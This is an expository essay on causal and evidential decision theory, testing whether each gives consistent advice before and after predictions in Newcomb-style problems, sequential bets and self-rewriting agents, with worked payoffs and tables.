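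CDT's advice changes once an agent has been copied, just as it changes once the prediction has been made about the woman with the boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an artificial agent playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the copy cooperates, CDT values cooperating at $2p$ and defecting at $2p + 1$, so it recommends defecting. Since identical agents do the same thing, both get 1. Someone who could edit the program before the copying would, by causal reasoning, make it cooperate, because the edit would affect both agents. After the copying, an edit would affect only one of them, so the same reasoning favours making the program defect.

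Some philosophers disagree about whether the decision in Newcomb's problem comes before or after the prediction. Neal insists that a proper Newcomb problem gives people plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, since anything they thought earlier might have influenced the prediction. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn holds that the real decision comes before the prediction even for someone who first hears of the problem afterwards, because her thinking only brings out a view she already had. If Spohn is right, her decision can cause the million to be in the box. Neal objects that people sometimes reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. This seems right, and it is enough to make the later choice a real one.

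*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* explores the more radical possibility that the agent should think she might herself be the prediction, an entity in the predictor's mind, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her. Suppose she gives this a probability $s$ and cares about the money that the person in the room will get. Choosing one box then gains 1,000,000 dollars with probability $s$ and loses 1,000 otherwise, so CDT recommends it once $s$ is above about 0.001. Her advice on Wednesday would then match her advice on Monday. However, this requires a strange belief about who she is, which the usual statement of the problem rules out.

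### The successor that CDT would choose

An AI that follows CDT and can edit its own program could try to escape the conflict by replacing itself. Yudkowsky's agent, which rewrote itself on 11 July 2018 to handle later predictions in a new way and earlier ones in the old way, is an example of what writers on the subject call "Son-of-CDT". *Son of CDT*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, describes a successor that takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both if the predictor inferred the successor's choice by examining the original agent. Any further programs that the successor writes will treat the same date as special.

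Suppose a CDT agent can write its successor after the predictor has examined the agent and filled the boxes. CDT recommends a successor that takes both boxes if the prediction was made before the rewrite, rather than a simpler one that always takes one box, even though one-boxers usually leave with the million. Let $q$ be the agent's credence that the million is there. The simpler successor will collect $q \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars on average. The successor with the exception will collect 1,000 dollars more, since writing either program leaves $q$ unchanged. This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, applied to writing a program. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that rewriting can't repair CDT, because every procedure a CDT agent would choose still ignores correlations that were in place before the rewrite.

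The successor passes the precommitment test from the day of its creation. It takes one box if the prediction is made after that day, as it would have committed itself to doing, and both boxes if the prediction was made before, since it would have seen no point in a commitment. An agent can therefore be consistent throughout its life and still take both boxes in some Newcomb problems. Someone who thinks that taking both is always a mistake needs an argument other than dynamic inconsistency against this agent.

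### Which theory would it pay to have?

Sjölander, in a preprint from June 2026, compares theories as a policymaker might, by asking how much people would get on average if somebody imposed a given theory on all of them. Let $x$ be the small sum and $z$ the large one. For a theory $d$, let $a(d)$ be the probability that people who follow it take both boxes and $y(d)$ the probability that the predictor expects them to. Then

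$$E[U(d)] = x\,a(d) + z\,(1 - y(d))$$

Under CDT everybody takes both boxes, so $a$ is 1. Under EDT nobody does, provided the predictor is accurate enough, so $a$ is 0. Subtracting one result from the other, CDT does better when

$$y(\text{CDT}) - y(\text{EDT}) < \frac{x}{z}$$

The left-hand side is the effect on the prediction of imposing one theory instead of the other. With the usual sums, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor remains 99 per cent accurate after the change of theory, the effect is 0.98 and people get 979,000 dollars more each under EDT. But a predictor might be accurate because it relies on people's age, sex and education, which a new theory wouldn't change. The effect would then be zero, and people would get 1,000 dollars more each under CDT. So the predictor's past accuracy, however high, isn't enough to determine which theory would make people richer.

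The best theory might even tell people to choose at random. If a small chance of taking both boxes hardly raises the predictor's suspicion but a larger one raises it steeply, an intermediate probability of taking both is best under Sjölander's formula.

This ranking is causal, since it compares what would happen if somebody changed the theory people follow. A two-boxer can accept all of it. She can agree that a policymaker should teach people on Monday to take one box, and still hold that on Wednesday each of them would get $1,000 more by taking both.

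Should people who have no particular reason to expect a predictor commit themselves to one-boxing now, just in case? Schwarz answers by imagining a second demon, who plays what he calls Newcomb's Revenge. She offers the same two boxes, but she has put the million in the opaque one only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Assuming the demon makes no mistakes, people disposed to one-box in the original problem then get 1,000 dollars, and people disposed to two-box get 1,001,000. Compared with two-boxers, one-boxers therefore get 999,000 dollars more in each encounter with the original predictor and 1,000,000 less in each encounter with the second demon. Schwarz says nobody can tell whether the commitment pays without knowing which of the two is more common.

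Schwarz doesn't see why his demon should count as less fair than the original predictor. Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem gives a reason, because it lets the outcome depend only on choices the agent faces at some point in the problem, and Schwarz's demon responds to a choice from a different problem. This rule works for comparing theories, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to commit to, because she would lose the million even if the demon was unfair. A reader of Schwarz's post replies, more usefully, that people judge each other's trustworthiness every day and reward it, while vengeful demons are rare. It's less clear how far this supports one-boxing, because ordinary people also care about their reputations and about each other, which often gives them causal reasons to be trustworthy.

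### An ordinary commitment problem?

Economists have studied conflicts of this kind in monetary policy since Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's work in 1977. A central bank wants workers and firms to expect low inflation so that they agree to modest wages. Once they have signed their contracts, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and firms foresee this and agree to higher wages instead, so the country gets high inflation and no extra jobs. The bank's ranking, from best to worst, is surprise inflation, expected low inflation, expected high inflation, and low inflation when everyone expected high. The Newcomb agent ranks her four outcomes in the same order.

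Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of "rational expectations" a perfect practical example of Newcomb's problem. On this theory, people forecast policy as well as their information allows. Weber (2016) makes the predictor a player with its own payoffs, who forecasts the agent's choice by working out the game's equilibrium. Weber then compares the result with the commitment problem.

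On this view, the puzzle needs no new theory of rational choice. Whether the agent should take one box or two depends on when she is deciding. If she can commit beforehand, she should commit to one box, and if she is already at the boxes, she should take both. Similarly, when a central bank has trouble keeping its promises, economists usually recommend giving it a legal target or an independent board rather than a different theory of rationality.

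One-boxers can accept the economist's whole account of Monday, because CDT and EDT agree that a binding commitment is worth making then. They disagree about Wednesday, where the economist sides with CDT without argument. The comparison with central banks shows that the situation is familiar, but the usual analysis of it assumes that once the workers have signed, the bank should consider only what its next move will cause.

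People who design artificial agents have another reply. A designer has to write a program on Monday that will still be running on Wednesday. Telling her to commit to one box doesn't tell her what general procedure to write, and a program that always picks the act with the best causal effects will take both boxes on Wednesday. The economist can answer that a program nobody can alter is itself a commitment device, so the designer has solved the problem in the usual way. The conflict would return if the program could rewrite itself after the predictor had read it. The economist's answer explains why a fixed program can do well, but the designer still has to work out which commitments to build in for situations she hasn't thought of.

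The bank also differs from the woman at the boxes because it will set policy again next year. If it surprises everyone now, they will expect high inflation for a long time. CDT may therefore recommend that the bank keep its promise even after the wage contracts are signed. Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb problem exclude such later effects because the agent cares only about a single round. If the woman has reached the boxes without a contract, she can only decide whether to leave 1,000 dollars behind, and commitment devices can't help her.

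## Evidential decision theory under the same test

EDT recommends one-boxing to the woman who hears about the boxes on Monday, both as a commitment that day and as an act on Wednesday. At both times, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing, so she takes one box even if she has not bound herself. This holds even if the predictor filled the boxes before she was born, because under EDT a commitment made after the prediction is still evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

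EDT passes here only because the agent's choice tells her something about the prediction. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells tried to bring EDT closer to CDT by denying that it does. They argued, roughly, that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires well enough already has any evidence her act could give her, so she may as well take the extra thousand. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that a later attempt of this kind can't reconcile the two theories without doubtful extra assumptions. If it could, EDT would fail where CDT fails, because on Monday the agent would still want to commit herself to one box.

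### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky constructed a problem in which the ordinary version of EDT fails and CDT passes. A volunteer in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda gives people a strong subconscious desire for chocolate, and the other for vanilla. The experimenters give each soda to a random half of the volunteers. The volunteer doesn't know which soda she is drinking and can't detect the desire by introspection. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda gets a million dollars after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets a thousand. Among earlier volunteers, 90 per cent of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90 per cent of those who ate vanilla, the vanilla soda.

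In front of the ice cream, EDT treats her choice as evidence about the soda:

$$V(\text{chocolate}) = 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

$$V(\text{vanilla}) = 0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

Suppose she could have fixed her flavour before she drank anything. A commitment made then is no sign of which soda she will get, so her chance of the million is one half either way:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla |
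|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the soda | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Chosen at the ice cream | 900,000 | 101,000 |

She would pay up to 1,000 dollars to commit herself to vanilla, but if nobody offers her the chance, she eats chocolate. CDT recommends vanilla at both times, because neither the commitment nor the ice cream affects which soda she drinks.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem, and set the predictor's accuracy at 90 per cent so that the numbers matched. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, although one said chocolate first. The sample is tiny, but it shows that someone who takes one box needn't be following EDT. In both problems, the three one-boxers chose the act they would have committed to in advance under either CDT or EDT.

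A defender of EDT can reply that an early commitment and a late choice provide different evidence. Before the trial, the volunteer would be glad to learn that she was going to eat chocolate without having committed herself, since that would be a sign that she was going to drink the lucrative soda. When she reaches the ice cream, she still thinks chocolate is the better news, and she prefers vanilla only when making a commitment in advance. Yudkowsky rejects this reply because the problem is time-invariant.

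The 90 per cent figure is easier to challenge. If every volunteer followed EDT, they would all eat chocolate, and their choices would be no evidence about the sodas. *Functional Decision Theory* defends EDT with the same objection to an older problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and recommends that philosophers abandon that problem. The volunteer in the Soda must likewise believe that figures from people who choose differently apply to her.

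Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that avoids this difficulty. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if it sent her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Suppose the probability of termites is 1 per cent and the predictor is never wrong. If she is disposed to pay, her average loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 10,990 dollars. If she is disposed to refuse, it is 10,000 dollars. Before any letter comes, EDT therefore recommends committing to refuse. Once she has the letter, EDT tells her to pay, because paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she does. She can fully understand how she makes decisions and still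 pay. CDT tells her to refuse at both times, since paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

### Two transparent boxes

EDT also fails in Newcomb's problem if the agent can see what is in both boxes. In this version, the predictor puts in the million if it expects her to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full.

EDT conditions on everything she knows, which now includes the contents. If she sees the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the values are $0 and $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes in either case. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, her decision can't give her any information about the contents once she knows them.

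Before the predictor acts, she would much rather commit to taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Under EDT, that commitment is worth 990,010 dollars, as it was under CDT, while a commitment to take both whatever she sees is worth 11,000. In this case, the two theories fail the test in the same way.

### Paying not to look

Now suppose that the second box is opaque again, but the agent can look inside it for free before choosing, and must pay to avoid looking. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells works out what EDT recommends when the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the expected value of looking is 101,000 dollars. If she doesn't look, she will take only the second box, which has an expected value of 900,000 dollars. Under EDT, she should therefore pay up to 799,000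 dollars to avoid looking.

Looking and then taking one box anyway would be even better, since it would save her the fee. Everitt and colleagues study a version in which looking and not looking are both free. When they apply EDT to whole policies, "look, then take one box" ties for best with "don't look, and take one box". But she would carry out only the second, because after looking she would want both boxes.

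This conflicts with a principle that sounds obvious, that free and reliable information can't make a rational agent expect to do worse. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of it in 1967. Let $E_k$ be the possible answers to some question, and let $U(A \mid E_k)$ be the value of act $A$ once the agent has learned that the answer is $E_k$. Then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_A U(A \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_A \sum_k P(E_k)\, U(A \mid E_k) = \max_A U(A)$$

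The left-hand side is what she can expect if she learns the answer first and then picks the best act for it. This can't be less than what she can expect from picking one act for all the answers. The equality on the right assumes that an act's value today is the average of its values after each possible answer.

Under EDT that assumption can fail. Suppose she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. After she looks, taking one box will be worth either $1,000,000 or nothing, which averages $500,000. Before she looks, it is worth $900,000, because taking one box is evidence that the box is full.

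Some philosophers blame the principle instead. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion clearly false. In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. The agent with the boxes would do the same thing whatever she saw, so by their rule she has no reason to look. That makes it easier to see why she might decline, but 799,000 dollars is still a lot to pay to protect herself from her next decision.

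David Lewis accused EDT of commending the ostrich, which avoids bad news, as rational, and this agent may seem to fit the description. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think her case is less damaging than that, because she pays to stop her later self from choosing something she now thinks worse, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. They offer a purer example, a prisoner whose captors will torture him if a fair coin landed tails. A light in his cell has a 90 per cent chance of flashing red if the coin landed tails and a 10 per cent chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to ensure the light is red in any later round, and then his captors erase his memory. If he is disposed to pay, the red light he sees may be rigged, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although no later choice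 depends on it. The calculation relies on disputed rules for reasoning about which round he is in, but the example does separate avoiding bad news from planning around a future reversal.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The story of the traveller dying in the desert is Derek Parfit's, and is known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, the driver wants 1,000 dollars on arrival, being left to die is as bad as losing a million dollars, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose she is equally accurate about honest promises. If the hitchhiker commits to paying, his expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,990 dollars. If he commits to keeping the money, it is 990,000 dollars. Once he is safe in town, CDT and EDT both advise him to keep the thousand, as they did when the driver wanted 100 dollars. EDT gives this advice because learning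 that he had paid would by then only be bad news.

*Functional Decision Theory* treats this as the transparent-box problem in another setting, with the rescue in place of the million:

| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to giving up the thousand | 990,010 | −10,990 |
| Commits to keeping the thousand | 11,000 | −990,000 |
| Gives it up with the million in view, or in town | 1,000,000 | −1,000 |
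| Keeps it with the million in view, or in town | 1,001,000 | 0 |

In both columns, the better commitment is worth 979,010 dollars more, and an agent who has made no commitment gains 1,000 dollars by not doing what it requires. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. The paper suggests that death in the desert is more vivid than money left in a box, and that cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't. If moral feeling explains the difference, the hitchhiker's case is poor evidence about what a selfish agent should do.

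### Leaving money in plain sight

*Functional Decision Theory* gives three arguments for leaving the thousand behind even when the million is visible. The first starts with a commitment to do this, which CDT and EDT would both recommend. It holds that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had committed, and that doing so takes fewer resources.

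The argument from information concerns an agent who pays to stay ignorant. An agent who always does what she would have committed herself to do can look in the box and still take only that box, so she never has a reason to pay to avoid looking.

The argument from utility is that people who would leave the thousand usually get more money, because a good predictor almost always fills the box for them and almost always leaves it empty for followers of CDT and EDT. The paper gives this argument priority. According to the paper, there would be nothing wrong with people binding or blindfolding themselves if they really needed to do so to get the most utility.

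The two-boxer answers that the money is already there, and that acting as if you had committed yourself doesn't get you what the commitment would have. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post named after the one-boxers' traditional taunt, compares the predictor to a host who offers a five-star menu to guests with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to those with a record of endorsing EDT. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Likewise, a person who sees a million and a person who sees an empty box face different choices, so comparing their winnings doesn't show which of them chose well. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls people who leave the thousand here insane.

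Followers of EDT are in an awkward position here, because they recommend taking both boxes when the boxes are transparent but dismiss this reply when one is opaque. According to *Why ain'cha rich?*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, reconciles these positions by comparing only people who have the same information when they choose. With an opaque box, one-boxers and two-boxers have the same information, and the one-boxers do better. Among people who can see a million, those who take both boxes do better. The post objects that this grouping already assumes EDT, but acknowledges that its preferred grouping, by what is in the box, is no more neutral.

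The precommitment test compares the agent only with herself, so it doesn't depend on how we group people. But like the traveller, she fails it only if we ask her which plan to adopt, because she always thought she should take both boxes if she saw them full.

### The baseball bets

Arntzenius proposed a case in which an agent who follows EDT seems to lose money even though nobody rewards or punishes agents for how they decide. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90 per cent of them. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 dollars or loses 1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

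EDT recommends the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning 2 dollars is better than winning 1, and losing 1 dollar is better than losing 2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT ignores the announcement, because by itself it gives no information about which team will win. She always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

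| | Hears she will win | Hears she will lose | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | +1 (90 per cent of games) | −2 (10 per cent) | +0.70 |
| Bets on the Red Sox | +2 (10 per cent of games) | −1 (90 per cent) | −0.70 |

The Red Sox bet is better whichever announcement Mary hears but worse on average, because her bet affects how often she should expect to hear good news. Before the predictor speaks, EDT uses the averages and recommends betting on the Yankees. Meacham points out that Mary would, if she could, bind herself at that stage to always bet on the Yankees, and would then do as well as the follower of CDT.

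Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object to using this case against EDT. Wells accepts that the argument fails and explains why. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees bet to do better, and EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox bet. After the announcement, she expects the Red Sox bet to do better, and EDT recommends it. EDT therefore never recommends the bet with the worse prospects on her evidence. This is a good defence against the charge that EDT knowingly picks the poorer bet, but it doesn't remove the reversal between the two times.

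CDT's gain of 70 cents depends on Arntzenius's assumption that the agent has no beliefs about how she will bet. Suppose she knows that she follows CDT, expects to bet on the Yankees, and hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, which makes betting on them better. If she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, she infers that the Yankees will win and wants to switch back. Betting on the Yankees has the higher causal value only while she gives them more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Wells concludes that such an agent would also pay a small fee to silence the predictor. The baseball case therefore shows a reversal in EDT, but it does not show that CDT is free of problems.

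### When foreseen evidence changes the advice

Arntzenius traces EDT's reversals to its violation of a principle called Weak Desire Reflection. The principle requires that an act seem as desirable to you now as you expect it to seem later, if all you do in between is learn something and conditionalise on it. The argument for it is an analogy with a friend who has your aims and your prior but has learned more than you. He can't tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you, and surely you should take his advice. Your later self is in the same position as this friend.

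CDT satisfies this principle in Newcomb's problem because it weighs outcomes by the plain probabilities of the $K_i$, and an agent who conditionalises expects those to stay the same on average. EDT uses the probability of a state given an act, which averages out differently:

$$P(S \mid A) = \sum_k P(E_k \mid A)\, P(S \mid A \,\&\, E_k)$$

For EDT, the weights are the probabilities of the evidence given the act. If fixing an act in advance is no sign of what the agent will observe, the weights are the same for every act, and EDT's advice doesn't change after the observation. For example, the landowner's plan to drill is no sign of how the survey will come out. But the hitchhiker's commitment to pay is a sign that he will reach the town, and Mary's bet is a sign of what the predictor will tell her. Once they have made the observation, EDT no longer counts that sign in the act's favor, so its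 advice can change.

In Newcomb's Soda, the new evidence is the volunteer's own choice of ice cream, not an observation of this kind. She knew from the start that her choice would be informative once the soda had influenced it. In all these problems, EDT's advice changes in response to evidence that the agent had foreseen and could have planned for. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent learns nothing about the opaque box between Monday and Wednesday, so EDT's advice does not change. CDT's advice changes anyway, because the predictor has acted by Wednesday.

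## Sequences of choices in which no one can precommit

In the tests so far, someone offers the agent a binding commitment, but a critic can also look for inconsistency when no one does. The critic takes a decision tree with two or more choice points, treats each complete plan as a single option, and works out which plan the theory would have the agent choose. The critic then works out what the agent would do if she chose one act at a time and predicted her own later choices, as a sophisticated chooser does. If those acts differ from the plan, the theory's advice about the whole sequence conflicts with its advice about the individual choices. The Allais money pump exposes this kind of conflict, but only in people who violate expected utility theory. The agents in this section maximise expected utility at every step.

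### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed described a problem called Newcomb Insurance in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which defends EDT. The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box is empty. The opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. She wins 25 dollars or loses 75 if she bets that it was right, and wins 75 or loses 25 if she bets that it was wrong. She knows all of this from the start, and she is almost certain that the predictor is right.

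| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Each figure is the sum of the contents of the box and the result of the bet. For example, if she takes both boxes when the predictor expected one, she finds 100 dollars, but a bet on "right" loses 75 and leaves her with 25.

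A sophisticated chooser starts with the bet. If $R$ is the predictor's accuracy, betting on "right" is worth

$$25R - 75(1 - R) = 100R - 75$$

which is positive whenever $R$ is above 0.75. So she will bet on "right", whichever boxes she has taken. At the first stage she therefore compares only the first and third rows of the table. If she thinks the predictor expected one box, taking one box gets her 125 dollars and taking both gets her 25. If she thinks it expected both, taking both gets her 25 dollars and taking one loses her 75. Either belief leads to a choice that confirms it, so CDT allows her to end up with either of the plans that include a bet on "right".

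But whatever the predictor expected, "both boxes, bet wrong" pays 50 dollars more than "one box, bet right", and "one box, bet wrong" pays 50 dollars more than "both boxes, bet right". So whether she takes one box or both, the acts CDT recommends form a plan that another plan dominates, although dominance is CDT's main argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. The clear box is oddly empty in this case, but Neal finds the same pattern when it contains any amount below 50 dollars.

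### "You could have done better"

Two-boxers often tell a one-boxer that she could have done better by taking both boxes. This complaint relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences, on which you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off. CDT violates the sequence version in Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed concludes that the original principle is "completely unmotivated", and that the case for two-boxing loses its main support.

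EDT violates the second principle as well. It recommends taking one box and betting on "right", because an agent who does so can expect about 125 dollars. Ahmed can accept this, since he wants to show that "you could have done better" is not an objection to anyone.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, accepts that CDT violates the principle for sequences but denies that this affects the principle for single acts. The point of the single-act principle is to make the most of the situation you are in, and at any moment you control only your present act. For this purpose, your later acts are like somebody else's. When two prisoners both confess, a different pair of choices would have been better for each, but this is no criticism of either prisoner, because neither could bring about the better pair alone.

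The figures support his claim. Suppose the predictor expected one box, and the agent is on course for 125 dollars. She would get 25 if she changed only her choice of boxes, and 75 if she changed only her bet. To get 175 she would have to change both, and there is no moment at which she can do that. She also shouldn't regret her first choice when she comes to bet. If she had taken both boxes, she would still have trusted the predictor and bet on "right", which would have made her 25, rather than the 175 she could have made by betting on "wrong".

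This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but the result is still strange, as Schwarz admits. Two prisoners have different aims, whereas this agent wants the same money at both stages and learns nothing in between except what she has just done. If she had to make both choices at once, by ticking two boxes on a form, CDT would no longer recommend taking one box and betting on "right". Schwarz thinks we should accept this because an agent filling in the form controls both choices, and an agent who makes them a minute apart doesn't. That will be hard to believe for anyone who expects a person to have more control over what she does a minute from now than over what a stranger does.

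### Which plan would she choose?

An agent who follows CDT can't settle on either of the two undominated plans as her best plan. Both include a bet on "wrong". If she leans towards "both boxes, bet wrong", she should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and then "one box, bet wrong" pays 75 dollars instead of −25. If she leans towards "one box, bet wrong", she should expect to find 100 dollars in the box, so taking both boxes looks better again.

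An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent is confident she will choose it. Schwarz holds that a follower of CDT can rationally choose only ratifiable options, and none of the four plans is ratifiable. She has to remain undecided, so she has no best plan that her later acts could contradict.

Schwarz regards this as a lucky accident, and removes it by letting the agent toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. Now there is one plan she can rationally choose, which is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong". The opaque box is then equally likely to be full or empty, and she can expect 75 dollars. But if she makes the two choices separately, she can take one box, bet on "right" and expect 125. According to the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she should do that, so she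 can't rationally carry out the plan.

She is also 50 dollars better off because she can't choose a plan. In Newcomb's problem the agent would pay to bind herself in advance, but here she should refuse the power to bind herself even if it were free. If she could commit to both acts together, she couldn't rationally intend to take one box, and the predictor would know it.

Whether CDT is consistent in such cases depends on how it handles problems with several ratifiable options. Permissive CDT allows any of them, while best-equilibrium CDT, Schwarz's own view, allows only those that offer the most to an agent who expects to choose them. Permissive CDT avoids the difficulty with the coin because it allows the agent to toss the coin at the first stage. After the toss she no longer trusts the prediction, so she bets on "wrong" as planned.

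A second example separates the two versions again. In Two Buttons, the agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor has foreseen both decisions and wired the buttons accordingly, with these payoffs in dollars:

| Plan | Predictor expected both presses | Predictor expected only the first | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press both | 10 | 12 | 10 |
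| Press only the first | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Press only the second | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Press neither | 0 | 15 | 0 |

"Press both" is the only ratifiable plan. If she expected to press only the first button, she would want to press neither and collect 15 dollars. If she expected to press only the second, or neither, she would expect to get nothing and would want to press both. Once she has pressed the first button, it is too late to press neither, so leaving the second button alone becomes ratifiable. That pays 12 dollars and pressing the second button pays 10, so best-equilibrium CDT forbids her to finish the only plan it allowed her to choose. Permissive CDT lets her finish it.

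Schwarz distinguishes several principles that people run together under the name of dynamic consistency:

| Principle | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| If she can rationally choose a plan, she can rationally carry it out | Holds, except perhaps in odd cases | Fails in the coin variant |
| If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each of its acts when she comes to it | Fails | Fails |
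| If she can rationally choose a plan, she can rationally choose the rest of it at any point along the way | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |

No follower of CDT should want the second principle, although it sounds harmless. For someone who is sure she will take one box, the plan "both boxes, bet wrong" has the highest expected utility. But once she has taken both, she can hardly still believe that she took one, so betting on "wrong" no longer looks good to her. Schwarz repairs the principle by judging the plan and its acts on the assumption that she will follow the plan. Both versions of CDT then satisfy it in most cases, given a debatable assumption about what she would do later if she acted as planned now. He doesn't know whether they satisfy it in what he calls bizarre cases, where an agent can't tell which of several equally good acts her later self would pick.

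Permissive CDT does better here, but it has trouble with another of Ahmed's problems, Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs the agent 1 dollar if the predictor expected her to press it and earns her 1 dollar if it didn't. Afterwards she may bet that the predictor was right, to win 50 cents or lose 1.50. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was, which she could have avoided by doing neither. Ahmed argues that CDT requires her to press if she thinks the predictor more likely than not expected it. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that she shouldn't still believe this after deliberating. If she decides not to press, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen that, so she will bet that it was right and win 50 cents. Best-equilibrium CDT recommends not pressing and then betting.

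Permissive CDT seems to allow the sure loss, because pressing is also stable. An agent who expects to press, and thinks she would bet in any case, expects to lose 1.50 by holding back. Schwarz suggests that if she held back after all, she might still believe that the predictor had expected her to press. She would then decline the bet and lose nothing, so pressing wouldn't be stable. This depends on what she would believe if she did something she is sure she won't do, which he admits isn't obvious. Neither version of CDT therefore avoids all of these problems, and a causal theorist who wants to avoid them all will need a third version.

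### Sixty dollars to change boxes

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, has a case that affects almost every version of CDT. It relies only on the rule that, when there are two options and one would have the higher causal value whichever she chose, she must choose that one. There are three boxes, and the payoffs in dollars depend on which box a predictor expected the agent to end up with:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
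|---|---|---|---|
| Ends up with A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Ends up with B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Ends up with C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are split equally between the other two boxes. The agent tells an assistant which box she wants. For 60 dollars, the assistant then offers to exchange it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C or C for A). She knew this offer was coming.

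Suppose she asked for A. She can now end up only with A or B, although there is still a 10 per cent chance that the predictor expected C. If $a$ is her probability that she will keep A, then

$$U(\text{keep A}) = 70a - 70$$

$$U(\text{pay for B}) = 70a - 60$$

Paying is better by 10 dollars whatever $a$ is, so she pays. The same calculation applies if she first asked for B or C, so she pays whatever her first choice. Once she has paid, she has an 80 per cent chance of an empty box and equal chances of winning and losing 100 dollars. The box is worth nothing on average, so her expected loss is 60 dollars. She could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and turning down the exchange.

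Defenders of causal decision theory usually say that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem because the predictor leaves more money for them. Gallow accepts that defence but says it doesn't work here, because someone indifferent between the two boxes would refuse to pay and would break even on average, with the same money in the same places.

The agent will even pay to have her options in a different order. Suppose that if she does nothing, she must first take or refuse A and then, if she refuses, choose between B and C. When choosing between just two boxes, she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C under CDT. She foresees that refusing A would leave her with C, so she takes A. For 60 dollars, she can have B offered first. Refusing B would then leave her with A, so she takes B. From the start, she is in effect choosing between A for nothing and B for 60 dollars, and she pays. Yet she could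 have had B without paying if she could have relied on herself to refuse A and then pick B over C.

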